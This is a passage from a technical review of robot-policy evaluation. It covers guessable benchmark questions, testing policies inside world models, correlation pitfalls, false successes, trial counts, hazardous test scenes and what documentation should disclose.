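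The generated questions were probably easier partly because they were simpler and more uniform. The ambiguity filter may have contributed by removing some hard questions, since it kept only those on which at least two of three people agreed. Gill and colleagues studied only two reading tests, but their result is a warning for robot builders too. A generated test can be too easy or favour the wrong model even if an audit finds that every question is valid.

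### Detecting answers from habit

A model can guess some test answers correctly without working them out, even when those answers were measured. In VSI-Bench, the spatial-reasoning test that Zhao and colleagues used for Ouroboros-Spatial, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A model can also easily guess the size of a dishwasher if it knows the usual size.

The simplest check is to test the model without the visual input. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions they had made from VSI-Bench's templates and the training rooms of the same three collections. They tested it with and without the video, on both the original benchmark and a "debiased" version with fewer guessable questions.

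| Test and model | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the original benchmark, training raised the model's score by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the gain was possible without video, so looking only at the score with video would overstate how much training had improved the model's perception of rooms.

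Brown and colleagues measure how much of a test can be guessed from the text alone. They split its questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used as the test. This training raised a small language model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. The gain was 5.4 points on MMStar, whose makers had chosen questions that need the image. All questions about one room should go into the same part, because otherwise the model can learn facts about the room from the training questions and use them to answer the test questions.

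The debiased version leaves out 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. Removing the same number at random left the gap between the trained model's sighted and blind scores at 12.4 points on average, so the increase to 16.7 is due to which questions were removed. Some shortcuts remain, since training still raised the blind score on the debiased version by 11.7 points, compared with 17.4 for the sighted score. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

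Zhao and colleagues' models did well on a debiased version, but testing them without the frames would measure more directly how much they rely on visual input. A builder can run a similar test on a robot by covering its cameras and leaving the glass in its usual place. If the robot still pours correctly, the test scenes vary too little to show whether it uses camera input.

### Scoring policies inside a world model

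Real trials are slow, so developers increasingly test policies inside a world model. The policy chooses an action from an image, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to those. A person or a judge model then labels the resulting video a success or a failure. *WorldGym* describes such a setup, with a vision-language model as the judge.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared simulated tests of robot policies with more than 1,600 real trials. They adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the eight-second videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

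The team also tested their best policy with new backgrounds, small and large distracting objects, and unfamiliar objects to handle. Predicted and real success correlated at 0.86 across these conditions. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and distracting objects the least. Some of the videos showed the policy reaching for a familiar banana instead of the pink brush named in the instruction, so the builder can see what to fix.

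They measured errors in the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation,

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

where R is a real success rate, n is the number of policies or conditions, and the maximum covers only those j that the simulator puts in the wrong order with i. For example, suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator swaps the last two. The violations are 0, 10 and 10 points, for a mean of 6.7. For the changed conditions, the measured value was 0.06, or 6 points, so the simulator confused only conditions with similar real success.

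The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly. It was also weak at simulating contact with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation measures whether predicted success rises in step with real success, and ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low. In *ProWorld* (2026), a world model trained without failure data had a correlation of 0.93 with real results. The fitted line was

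predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4

in percentage points, so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time. Training on failures changed the line to 0.82 × real + 10.5, which gives 19% for the same policy, while the correlation rose only to 0.95. A builder deciding whether a robot is ready to use needs the absolute error as well. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports it: additional training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, although the reference was a physics simulator and not a real robot.

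Pooling several tasks can also inflate a correlation. Suppose every policy succeeds about 90% of the time at lifting and 20% at pouring. A world model that has learned only which task is harder would show a high correlation, but it couldn't help choose between two pouring policies. *Physical Canvas* (2026) avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for each of four tasks. The average correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when the world model's training also included information about the state of the scene.

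The highest correlation between predicted and real success, 0.98 across six policies, comes from an easier test in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). The world model replayed the actions that the policies had taken in the real trials, so the policies never had to react to the world model's mistakes. *PlayWorld* (2026) let policies act inside the world model and reports a correlation of 0.88.

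Tests of a policy in a world model can become unreliable when the model generates video in fewer steps. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ran three policies on 17 tasks in five world models. With ten steps per frame, the results had correlations with real success of between 0.49 and 0.62. With two steps, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for the three world models whose compressed images had been optimised only for reconstruction. They were 0.51 and 0.67 for the two whose compressed images had also been optimised to be predictable.

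Some automatic quality scores are higher for worse world models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, had people score whether generated episodes ended the same way as the real ones. World models with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.45), because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but doesn't respond to any action. A general-purpose judge's ratings of physical interaction also correlated slightly negatively with the human scores. The team found that errors build up as each generated segment becomes the input for the next, so a model that looks good for a few seconds may give the wrong result for a long task.

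### False successes and wrong failures

The most dangerous error is a false success, such as a grasp in *WoVR* or the lifting of a milk carton in *MiraBench* (2026) that happens only in the generated video. This error is common. Xu and colleagues tested a released model on 484 action sequences that had failed in simulation, and it rated 79% of them as successes. In tests on 15 failed attempts by a real robot arm, models that had not trained on the team's failure data predicted an outcome closer to success for 12 to 15 of them.

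Training on attempts that the team had altered and then carried out reduced the 79% to 30%. It also raised the share of successful attempts that the model rated as failures to 38%, from 31% for a model trained equally long on the original data. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. A test that used only failed attempts would have missed this second problem, so a test needs both kinds of attempt.

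A world model can also predict the right success rate while getting the type of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drops a cloth on its way to a basket, while the world model shows it grasping the basket instead. Both count as failures, but the first calls for a better grip and the second for better planning. In one set of simulated tasks, seven world models mispredicted the frequencies of planning and execution failures by 16 to 34 points on average. Even the model that tracked success rates best was poor at predicting the stage at which different policies failed.

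The world models also missed the conditions in which a policy stops working. Moving the basket slightly could make a policy's success rate fall sharply in the reference simulator, but 95.2% of the world models' responses to such changes were too small. A builder who relies on such a model may think a policy is safe well outside the range where it works.

### How many real trials to run

Suppose the policy trained on real pours fills the glass in 9 of 20 trials and the policy trained on both kinds of data does so in 13 of 20. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its 95% margin is approximately

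1.96 √[0.45 × 0.55/20 + 0.65 × 0.35/20] = 0.30

The true difference could be from 10 points in favour of the real-only policy to 50 points in favour of the other. Detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take about 95 trials per policy, and half that difference would take about 390. A single policy's success rate is uncertain too. NVIDIA calculates that 90% success in 70 trials gives a 95% interval of 80.5% to 95.9%, and that narrowing it to about 2 points either side takes 1,030 trials.

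Starting both policies from the same 20 scenes can reduce the margin of error. Suppose both succeed in 8 scenes, only the first in 1, only the second in 5, and neither in 6. The totals are still 9 and 13, but the margin of error on the difference shrinks from 30 points to about 22, because differences in difficulty between scenes now cancel. The operator should alternate the policies, in case the lighting or the gripper changes during the day, and whoever scores the trials shouldn't know which policy was running.

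The same problem affects studies of world models. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares predictions with only five real trials per task and policy, so a single trial can change the real average by up to 20 points.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ask whether combining a few real trials with many simulated ones can give a valid interval for real performance. One standard approach uses the real trials to correct the simulator's average. Suppose a world model predicts success in 70% of 1,000 random scenes. In another 50 random scenes, it predicts 36 successes and the real robot achieves 29. The world model overestimates the success rate in those 50 scenes by 14 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 56%.

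How much this helps depends on how accurately the world model predicts individual scenes. If its predictions are wrong in 11 of the 50 trials (9 false successes and 2 false failures), the margin of error is about 13 points, hardly better than the 14 points from the real trials alone. If its only errors are the 7 false successes, the margin falls to 10 points. A world model can therefore rank policies well and still save few real trials.

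### Choosing rare and hazardous cases

A random sample of test scenes will contain few dangerous ones, so the builder needs a separate set of dangerous scenes. The builder should also report results for the two sets separately, because a combined average would not show how well the model does on either.

Choromanski and colleagues generated hazardous scenes by computer and kept those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain something that could be unsafe to handle, such as a knife or a full glass. Working out what was safe had to require both the picture and the request. The robot also had to resolve an ambiguity, such as which of two bottles to pick up, where to put an object down, how to hold it or how to move near a person. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over electronics, because a separate filter can refuse those before the robot moves.

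The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it left a pair of scissors on the keyboard when told to close a laptop. The real robot did the same when the team reproduced both scenes with props. However, a Gemini model had chosen the scenes for testing a Gemini policy, so hazards that Gemini models overlook may be missing. Accident reports, failed teleoperation recordings and examples that the data filter rejected can supply other hazards. A hazard that never appears in simulation still needs a real test with props.

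Another way to find difficult cases is to look for the point where the policy stops working. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues change one thing at a time, such as an object's position, orientation or size, and choose pairs of similar scenes where the policy succeeds less often in one than in the other. A builder could move the glass towards the edge of the robot's reach in steps of two centimetres. The chosen positions then need new trials, because some of the largest drops in the first round will be due to chance.

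### What the documentation should disclose

Other people can repeat an audit only if they know exactly what the builder generated, removed and tested.

| Part of the work | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Origin | The origin record, exact model versions, prompts, settings and random seeds |
| Real recordings | Collections and splits, and which recordings adapted the generator |
| Filtering | Rules and judge prompts, acceptance rates by category, the rejected examples |
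| Error audit | Definition of an error, sampling method, each reviewer's verdict on each item |
| Coverage | The list of required situations and the number of valid examples of each |
| Training | Steps, share of real data, number of runs, cost of each dataset |
| Test | Starting scenes, rule for success, who or what scored, the result and video of every trial |

Small scoring choices can change a result, so the release should include the scoring code too. On CV-Bench, Brown and colleagues found that their text-only model gained 13.1 points from training on the test's questions. The gain would have been 18.4 points if they had counted unreadable answers as wrong instead of giving them credit for a random guess. They report both figures and the exact revision of each dataset. Scardecchia and Yang name the model that judged their robot trials, Claude Opus 5.5, and list the parts of the research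 in which they used AI tools. With that information, a reader can check whether the judge is related to the generator.

Published test questions can end up in later training data, as Omni-MATH's did. To guard against this, a team can keep some measured scenes private, publish how it chose them, and replace any it releases.
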